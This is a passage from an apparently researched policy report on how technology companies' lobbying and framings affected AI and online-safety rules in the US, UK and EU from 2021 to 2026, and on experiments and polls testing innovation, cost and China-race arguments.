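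By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major new proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI and Google had asked for that in March 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with a bill to ban superintelligent AI. None of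 these bills has become law.

The incidents are a fairly convincing explanation for this change. Companies made much the same arguments about China and a patchwork of state laws in 2026 as in 2025, so those arguments cannot account for the stricter proposals. The incidents were new, and some provisions seem to be written in response to them. For example, the SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended harm to outsiders would cover a case like the Australian one.

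These focusing events may not have changed how legislators acted. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act passed their legislatures before any of them happened, so legislators did not need an incident to act. Trahan's bill revised an earlier text. Public anger over data centres and jobs was growing in the same months, and nearly all the sponsors belong to the party that was about to win the midterms. Nobody has published an internal record showing that a member of Congress changed position because of the Medicare breach. OpenAI also decided what to disclose and when, whereas the companies involved in San Bernardino and Frances Haugen's leak had no control over the news.

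So far the incidents have affected only proposals. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control that Congress, but the president can veto the bills.

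## Pressure on European and British regulators, 2021 to 2026

While American legislators argued about whether to regulate AI at all, companies were also pressing officials in London and Brussels over laws those officials had already drafted or passed. This pressure is easier to study because the officials' published positions can be compared with what they did next. Three disputes allow this comparison: the scanning of private messages, the enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, and the starting date of the AI Act's main rules.

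### Private messages and the Online Safety Act

The British government published a draft of its Online Safety Bill in May 2021. It required platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children, and it let Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The early versions also gave the largest platforms duties about posts that were legal but harmful to adults. Conservative politicians and free speech campaigners called these duties censorship, and in November 2022 the government removed them. Platforms disliked the duties too, but ministers faced more pressure from their own party.

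The companies fought hardest over a different clause, which allowed Ofcom to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, even in private messages. For end-to-end encrypted services, the usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a picture before the phone encrypts it.

In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, who runs the non-profit messaging service Signal, told the BBC that it "would absolutely, 100% walk" out of Britain rather than weaken its encryption. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said his service would rather let Britain block it, and noted that 98 percent of its users lived elsewhere. WhatsApp's threat was more serious politically because tens of millions of British people used it, including most of the politicians who would vote on the bill.

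On 6 September 2023 a junior minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that "a notice can only be issued where technically feasible". Newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government said its policy had not changed, and the clause on message scanning became law that October as part of the Online Safety Act. The Act already required scanning technology to be accredited before Ofcom could demand its use, so the minister had added little more than a public assurance. British judges consult such assurances only when a law's wording is ambiguous, and a later minister could take another view. In December 2024 Ofcom began consulting on how accurate the technology would have to be, and by the end of 2025 it had not ordered any service to scan messages.

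The companies' threats probably helped to produce the assurance, but ministers also had a technical reason to give it, because nobody could point to a working system that met the companies' objections. Two senior British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, had argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be made safe. Apple had thought so too, and in August 2021 it announced software that would compare photographs on the iPhone itself with known abuse images. Researchers soon produced unrelated pictures that the software treated as identical, critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

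### The secret order to Apple

The British government can also use an older law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not disclose the order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's online backups so that Apple holds no key, and covered customers worldwide.

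On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain. It said it had "never built a backdoor or master key to any of our products", much as Tim Cook had argued against the FBI in 2016. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the judges rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

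Apple could not lawfully describe the order, so others argued against it publicly. President Trump compared it to something China would do. His director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, called it a violation of Americans' privacy, and on 18 August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British customers' data.

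The Home Office's second order to Apple left out Americans, on whose behalf American officials had objected. Apple's security argument applied just as strongly to this order, since a weakness built for British accounts is still a weakness in Apple's systems. The Home Office would not have issued the second order if that argument had persuaded it. Apple's lawsuit and Britain's wish for a good trading relationship with the United States may also have contributed to the change, and neither depended on how anyone described encryption.

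Withdrawing the setting was also a weak way to put pressure on the British government. Apple holds the keys to ordinary backups and can hand them over under a warrant, so the withdrawal gave investigators much of the access they wanted to new customers' data. The setting was still unavailable in Britain at the end of 2025.

### The European scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would let courts or independent authorities order a service to scan its users' messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents called it Chat Control. Supporters had some evidence that scanning finds crimes. Facebook stopped scanning European users' messages in December 2020, when an EU privacy law began to cover messaging services, and the American clearing house for reports of abuse material received 58 percent fewer reports concerning the EU over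 the next 18 weeks. The EU then passed a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily.

The Parliament decided in November 2023 that any scanning orders should be targeted and should exclude encrypted messages. The member states could not agree. Approving a text takes 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so Germany and a few allies can block it. In October 2025, when Denmark chaired the Council and was seeking votes for compulsory scanning, Signal said it would leave the market rather than comply. Hundreds of researchers had signed a letter of protest, and thousands of citizens were writing to politicians. Within days the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that scanning without suspicion must be taboo in a state governed by law. Denmark dropped compulsory scanning from its proposal at the end of the month.

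The Council adopted its position on 26 November 2025. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who object that the new version "drops the explicit obligation" but rewards or penalises services according to whether they scan voluntarily.

Signal made its threat just before the German decision and may have influenced it. But Germany's previous government had also opposed scanning encrypted messages, and the letters from citizens arrived the same week. Hubig also gave a constitutional reason, whereas American officials in the 1990s had listened mainly to warnings about lost sales. The companies were part of a coalition that could block a vote without their help.

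By late 2026 encrypted messages were provisionally out of the regulation entirely, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The article's Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), describes a German diplomatic cable in which France counted this as a concession by the governments to the Parliament. The cable is fairly good evidence that this concession was the immediate cause, but it does not show who had persuaded the Parliament three years earlier.

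The remaining dispute is about messages without end-to-end encryption. According to the cable, at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning an adult's attempt to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. The Parliament wanted searches only for known images and only among particular users, with approval in advance. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the Council's chair had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes a plan to bypass the Parliament's negotiators.

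Ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and negotiators were due to meet on 8 December. Nearly 600 scientists published another protest the day before the ambassadors' meeting, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). A temporary law adopted in July lets companies keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028, so a failure to agree would change little at first.

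Client-side scanning does not "break" encryption. The better objection is that a message is no longer private if the phone inspects it before encrypting it. A group of cryptographers concluded in 2021 that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, answers that matching known images works and protects privacy. Companies have matched images for years on services whose messages they can read, but Apple's failure concerned scanning on the phone, which is harder to secure.

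### The censorship charge against the Digital Services Act

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg combined the censorship and innovation frames in one sentence, complaining that European laws were "institutionalising censorship" and made it "difficult to build anything innovative there" (Reuters, *We do not censor social media, EU says in response to Meta*, 2025). He also said that Meta would work with Donald Trump, then the president-elect, to resist foreign governments.

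The Commission denied the charge but defended itself badly. According to Reuters, it said the Digital Services Act had never required platforms to remove lawful content, only content that might be harmful, for example to children or to Europe's democracies. Harmful content is often lawful, so the second half of the answer undermined the first. Besides its rules on illegal posts, the act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. Lawful posts can add to those risks, and a company may decide it is safest to hide them.

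American politicians made this argument before Zuckerberg did. In August 2024 Commissioner Thierry Breton warned Elon Musk about the act before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Three days later Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Breton in protest. Meta's video came five months after that, so Zuckerberg was adopting the position of the party about to take power.

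The strongest case that European regulation limits Americans' speech rests on documents the companies supplied under subpoena. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an internal TikTok document described changes to the company's worldwide rules as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The changes covered misinformation that undermines public trust and media shown out of context. Google employees wrote that they had no real choice about joining the EU's supposedly voluntary codes. Platforms mostly apply the same rules everywhere, so a rule written to satisfy Brussels also limits what Americans can post.

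The documents support the committee's central claim that European law changed global rules, but they do not show that the act required TikTok to choose that wording or apply it worldwide. The committee's staff, who work for one party, also selected the exhibits from thousands of documents. The act does protect against excessive deletion by requiring platforms to give reasons for removing a post and let the user appeal. The committee called the first fine under the act the culmination of a campaign to control the internet, but no post was at issue in that decision.

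### Tariffs, visas and the fine on X

That decision took two years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued provisional findings in July 2024. The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025) reports that the Commission missed its target of finishing by the summer of 2025. Three officials said a decision would probably come after the trade talks with Washington, in which Trump was threatening 30 percent tariffs. One said, "It's all tied up." The Commission denied any link.

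In August 2025, the joint EU-US statement on trade was delayed because Washington wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Bloomberg Law's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025). The EU refused to include any. *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) gives a different explanation for the investigation's slow progress, which is that officials were anxious to get the procedure right in their first major case.

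Both explanations are plausible and compatible. A first decision would certainly be challenged in court. But the Irish Times also points out that the act sets no deadline for a decision, unlike the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission had fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million that April. The Commission issued those fines despite trade talks, but it waited where the law allowed it to.

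On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue check mark that anyone could buy, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. A day earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had said the EU was about to punish X "for not engaging in censorship".

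On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to censor Americans. They were Breton, two leaders of the German group HateAid, and the heads of the Global Disinformation Index and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which track disinformation and online abuse. The bans made work harder for people who supply evidence to regulators, but they did not stop the Commission from opening another case against X on 26 January 2026, after users got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. X also gave way on part of the first case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's promise of a better advertising archive and more access for researchers.

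X is still contesting the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support its case. An American official complained about attempts to control "American engines of innovation and economic growth", again using the innovation frame (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission's spokesman replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and would defend its position.

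### Enforcement in 2026

Enforcement became faster and the fines larger in 2026.

| Company | Provisional findings | Fine | Amount | Main breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | July 2024 | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading check marks, advertising archive, data for researchers |
| Temu | July 2025 | First half of 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | June 2025 | July 2026 | €550 million | Poor assessment and control of the same risk |

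The time between the provisional findings and the fine was 17 months for X, 13 months for AliExpress and less than a year for Temu. Officials may have taken longer with X because the procedure was new or because X was American, and these times fit both explanations.

The amounts are just as ambiguous. Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned marketplaces, account for €750 million of the €870 million in the table, or 86 percent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Commission treats a failure to assess risks as a particularly serious breach, which would justify a larger fine than X's, and that the Commission counted the law's novelty in AliExpress's favor. It is also easier to prove that toys are unsafe than to prove a risk to democracy. Yet The New York Times reported in April 2025 that officials were considering a penalty for X that might exceed $1 billion, far more than the final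 fine.

The European Commission also pursued American companies. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a survey for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the problem "incomplete and arbitrary". It also challenged infinite scrolling and autoplay, features that bring in much of the platforms' revenue. The center has an interest in the subject, since its chief executive was among the five people Washington barred, but the cases it lists are public. On 3 December 2026, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements that Europeans had seen billions of times.

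Meta has so far settled instead of paying fines. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that the Commission closed one case in November after the company promised to make it easier to report illegal posts and appeal against deletions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, now presented enforcement as a defence of free speech, saying people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report such content "or protect their freedom of expression online".

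The censorship charge seems to have changed how the Commission talks about the act and perhaps which cases it finishes first. The completed cases concern check marks, counterfeit goods and complaint forms, which an official who wanted to avoid the charge would have picked, but they are also the cases with the clearest evidence. Alaphilippe, who runs a European group that studies disinformation, complains in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission announced its first fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and never published the decision. The US House of Representatives published it in January. The Commission told his group that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. There is better evidence that the Commission is cautious about publicity than that it is cautious about fines.

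### Calls to delay the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027.

Lobbying continued after the Act passed. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made the companies' argument in a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. SOMO points out that he named the Act as an example of excessive regulation, and that he heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation. SOMO also reports that in the first half of 2025 large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once every working day, most often about AI. The industry spent €151 million on lobbying in the EU in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2021, according to TechCentral.ie's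 *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." But on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. The Parliament and the Council amended the part on AI and adopted it in June 2026.

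| Request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems | Up to 16 months, less if standards were ready sooner | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| Two-year pause for AI built into products | Up to 12 months, on the same condition | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | No | No |
| Take machinery out of the Act, as German manufacturers wanted | No | Yes, though the Commission may add AI requirements to the machinery rules |

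The companies got most of the delay they wanted in the rules for high-risk AI, but none in the rules for general-purpose models, where the largest American developers had the most at stake. Other changes went against industry. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses and a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator.

### Missing standards as a rival cause

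SOMO writes that lobbying after the Act passed "has borne fruit" in the omnibus. The obvious alternative explanation is that the high-risk rules were not ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for the supporting technical standards by April 2025, but they were late. The Commission's own guidance on which systems count as high-risk was due in February 2026, but according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a draft appeared in July, at about the same time as the final omnibus text.

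The pattern of the delay supports this explanation. Companies had asked for a pause in two sets of rules. The Commission delayed the set that lacked standards but not the set for general-purpose models, for which it had published a code of practice in July 2025. If the competitiveness argument alone explained the delay, the Commission should have delayed both. Virkkunen had also said in June 2025, a month before the companies' letter, that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late. Regnier departed from that position in July, when he flatly ruled out a delay.

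Still, the missing standards did not force a delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but it may prove compliance in other ways. Enforcing the rules without standards would have been expensive and confusing for companies, especially small ones. Delaying meant deciding that this burden outweighed another 16 months without protection for job applicants and borrowers, and arguments about competitiveness were about that choice. The standards bodies were also not independent of the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies, but it did not show that they had deliberately slowed the work.

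The adopted text also goes further than the missing standards can explain. The Commission had tied the new dates to the standards, so the rules would have started earlier if the standards were finished earlier. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, which give companies certainty but no longer allow the protections to start early. The missing standards also do not explain the treatment of machinery, which German industry had sought for its own reasons.

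Once the Commission had proposed a delay, refusing it became difficult. Companies had reason to stop preparing, but without a new law the original date of 2 August 2026 would still have applied to them. The new law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute" according to the law firm Garrigues.

Legislators used the same deadline to add restrictions. After the scandal over Grok's images, they banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent. They also gave developers less time to mark the output of existing systems as artificial than the Commission had proposed. Both changes took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the high-risk rules.

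## Experiments on voters and lawmakers

Companies made their case in Sacramento, London and Brussels during elections, scandals and trade talks, so nobody can say what officials would have done without it. Experiments avoid this problem on a small scale by randomly assigning who hears an argument. Researchers have run them on state legislators, officials and tens of thousands of voters. The innovation frame has fared better than the race frame, but hardly any of the results concern a real vote.

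### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, tested whether stories or expert facts do more to interest lawmakers in AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300, an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls that only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each pair had one email about economic and international competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

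The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group among offices that received expert information, and 34 percent higher among those that received a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails about competition, including a race with China, did as well as emails about ethics, including a wrongful arrest, among both Republicans and Democrats.

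These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 percent rise would mean 13 or 14 of every 100. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, since it may have come from an aide or from a legislator who wanted to rebut the story. Some of the increase may come from the links, since people would rather open a story about an arrest than an organisation's home page. The sender was a non-partisan think tank with nothing to sell, and it sent the emails a year before ChatGPT's release. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive than others, so the same emails would probably have less effect now.

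### Briefings from lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) came closer to what companies do, although the bills concerned veterans and higher education, not technology. It describes four experiments with working lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. One lobbyist was a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans, one worked for a private college, and one was president of a trade association for colleges. Each gave randomly chosen legislators facts about pending bills or budget items. In the veterans experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to other randomly chosen legislators.

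| Experiment | Sign of support | No briefing | Briefing from lobbyist | Briefing from staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans bills, 2016 | Co-sponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Education budget, 2016 | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% | Not tested |
| Education budget, 2017 | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Student aid, 2018 | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

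The lobbyists made no detectable difference in any of the four. The staff member did, but the gain fell from 10 percentage points to about 4 once the researchers adjusted for a chance difference in which bills each group heard about. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. This lends some support to Wang's claim that European officials found Mistral more credible than Google when both made the same argument about competitiveness.

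These results don't show that lobbying is ineffective. Only 24 legislators were assigned to the veterans' advocate, and so few legislators tweeted about the education budget that a small effect could not have been detected. The lobbyists were also asking for support, while technology companies mostly want to stop a bill. Most important, the northern experiments left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist needed to reach all of them and would not leave that to random assignment. Party leaders decided the fate of the Kids Online Safety Act in the House.

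The lobbyists supplied technical facts, without the dinners, donations and long acquaintance that often come with lobbying. Camp and colleagues mention another experiment in which lobbying a legislator's aide did change the legislator's public position, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol building. Access seems to have mattered more than the argument in that experiment.

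### How AI became a party issue

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed up the 2021 emails by asking the same legislators to complete a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129 did, about 2 percent, and none were from California or Texas. Of these, 73 percent chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one saying that its benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks easy enough to address. Among those who answered, the innovation frame was then the minority view in both parties, with 70 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats choosing the statement about risks.

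The parties differed more over what to do. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies higher than Democrats did among the groups legislators should listen to, by a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). A company's warning therefore has a better chance of persuading Republicans, however it is worded.

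Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state laws through their hearings and votes. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican named Greg Chaney sponsored a bill on the software that courts use to judge whether a defendant should be released before trial. Supporters first said that the software could be racially biased, which other Republicans disputed. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors, and the bill passed unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was one of the bill's main promoters and used the argument about openness to help get it passed.

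The argument for the bill had changed, but legislators had also weakened it by removing the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so either change could have won the votes.

In both Illinois and Colorado, Republican support varied from bill to bill. Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI would judge their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote, but some Republicans supported a 2022 law on facial recognition. In the hearings on that law, six academics supported it and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

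Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI stays nonpartisan while legislators describe it as a new problem, and becomes partisan once they tie it to an older dispute, such as the one over racial justice. The four cases fit this argument, but they also differ in who testified, how strict the law was and whether it applied to business or government. All four bills became law, so the study can't be used to learn which arguments defeat a bill, which is usually what companies want to know.

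*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys. Republicans remained less supportive than Democrats, but by 2023 a majority of them favoured regulation. The arrival of ChatGPT may explain much of the rise.

An experiment at the Geneva Graduate Institute suggests which arguments for regulation persuade conservatives. For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 experts and officials, then randomly assigned 1,310 people in the EU and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. The project's participants included policymakers, their advisers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. The passages on disinformation and children's safety influenced conservatives more than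 liberals, who already supported regulation more. This matches events in 2025, when Republican concern for children helped defeat the ban on state AI laws.

Abendroth-Dias reports no effect sizes in the conference abstract. The abstract also omits how many of the 1,310 participants were policymakers, so the result may mostly describe ordinary voters. All the participants read about a danger, but none read a company's argument against regulation, so the experiment can't show how well concern for children holds up against one.

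### Naming the cost of a rule

Two economic arguments went head to head in spring 2023, when Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed 3,500 people in each of five EU countries: France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. They asked about six policies, such as higher taxes on firms that replace workers with software. One policy would give workers or trade unions more say over new technology at work. Respondents fell at random into four groups:

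- The control group read only the proposal.
- Another group also read that it could protect workers whose jobs technology threatened, such as older and less educated people.
- Another read that it could "reduce economic growth" and make their country less competitive.
- The last group read both arguments.

The warning about growth lowered support for regulation, while the point about protecting workers raised it slightly. Among people who read both, the two effects added up, and support fell because the warning was stronger. The pattern was very similar in all five countries. The warning resembles the argument that European executives made in their open letter against the AI Act that summer.

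The arguments were not evenly matched, though. One promised help to some workers and the other warned of harm to the whole country, so the warning gave far more people a reason to care. For some of the six policies, the warning was about higher prices or poorer service rather than growth. Neither claim came with evidence, and respondents who read that a policy "could" reduce growth had no way to ask by how much.

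In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested three kinds of argument on large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. The arguments concerned the risks of AI, the costs of regulation, and alternatives to government rules, in areas including privacy, misinformation and discrimination. All three kinds could change opinion in most of the countries. In most areas, naming the costs lowered support for regulation the most.

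This is the best experimental evidence that the innovation frame works on the public. Companies also use the argument about alternatives when they offer voluntary testing in place of a law. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so "the most" could still mean a few points. A plausible explanation is that people have heard about the dangers of AI for years, in films and the news, but have seldom thought about what a rule would cost. If so, the cost argument works partly because it is new, and its effect should fade as people become familiar with it.

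### Choosing between safety and innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals differed in their aim (protecting people's safety against AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. A short text before each set of three described benefits and risks at similar length.

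Across all pairs, participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly four times the gap between government and company rules or between international and national ones. This figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, so those choices could not show a preference between the two aims. In the other pairs, participants chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time and the innovation proposal about 40 percent.

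The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. It did not differ between left-wing and right-wing respondents. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Those with high incomes, good educations and managerial or professional jobs favoured it less, which may help companies, since most of the people they lobby belong to that group.

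AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a simpler survey of 6,961 people in six countries, only three of which were also in Lundgren and Tallberg's study. Respondents picked three things that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in all six countries, and innovation ranked below economic well-being.

People can prefer safety to innovation and still become less supportive of a rule when they hear about its cost. Lundgren and Tallberg measured what people prefer, while Gallego and Kuo measured how far an argument moves them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people support a rule. A warning about cost persuades 12 of them to stop supporting it, and a warning about danger wins over 4 of the 20 doubters. The cost argument changes three times as many minds, but 68 people still support the rule after hearing it. High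 support also leaves fewer people for arguments in favor of regulation to convert.

The two studies also asked about different things. The conjoint experiment presented innovation as a goal that a regulation might pursue, and did not tell respondents that a safety rule would make them poorer. Gallego and Kuo's respondents read about costs caused by the rule itself. A person can want a law to promote safety and still like it less after learning its costs.

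### The race with China

Change Research, a polling firm, did ask voters to weigh regulation against a drawback. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. The results were much the same in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, where the drawback was less competitive American companies.

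But most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China down. They hold both views, and the question forced them to rank the two. Agreeing to fall behind China is also easy when it is hypothetical, and a factory closing in respondents' own town might matter more to them.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's framing of AI as a race for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54 percent to 34 percent.

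Telling people that their country would lose some control can also change their answers. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people by the non-profit Fathom in early 2026. Support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47 percent to 34 percent when respondents were told the United States would have to cede control. This is among the clearest signs that naming a trade-off matters, although the respondents were weighing an international arrangement and not a domestic law.

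People outside the United States may be more willing. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in the six countries of the cost study between June and August 2024. Respondents preferred agreements that many countries joined, that the United Nations led and that included some means of enforcement. An agreement that also bound China would make the race frame much less persuasive, but none was available.

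In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, included arguments against regulation in its poll questions and still found that 78 percent of 1,007 likely voters supported mandatory safety standards, while 8 percent wanted no regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66 percent to 21. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports similar results from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists. The sponsorship of these polls is a reason for caution, since the SB 1047 polls had already shown that wording can affect results.

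The super PAC Leading the Future found in May that 52 percent of registered voters expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, in *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, asked voters to choose among four descriptions of AI, and 36 percent chose "a big threat" while only 8 percent chose "exciting". Optimism about AI and support for rules are separate questions, so a poll's sponsor can ask whichever one gives the more favorable result.

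Researchers were already testing arguments about an AI race in 2018. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford, describes a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that either urged heavy investment to stay ahead, quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or combined that risk with Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity. The researchers asked how far people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China.

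Only the Musk article had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead changed little, but this is weak evidence against the race frame because the control group had also read about an arms race, so the article may have had nothing left to add. Surprisingly, Hawking's version had no clear effect, though it gave the same warning of war. The messenger, the ending or chance may explain the difference. On average, people agreed weakly with both competing and cooperating, and many saw no conflict between the two. But only 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

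### Whose frames Congress follows

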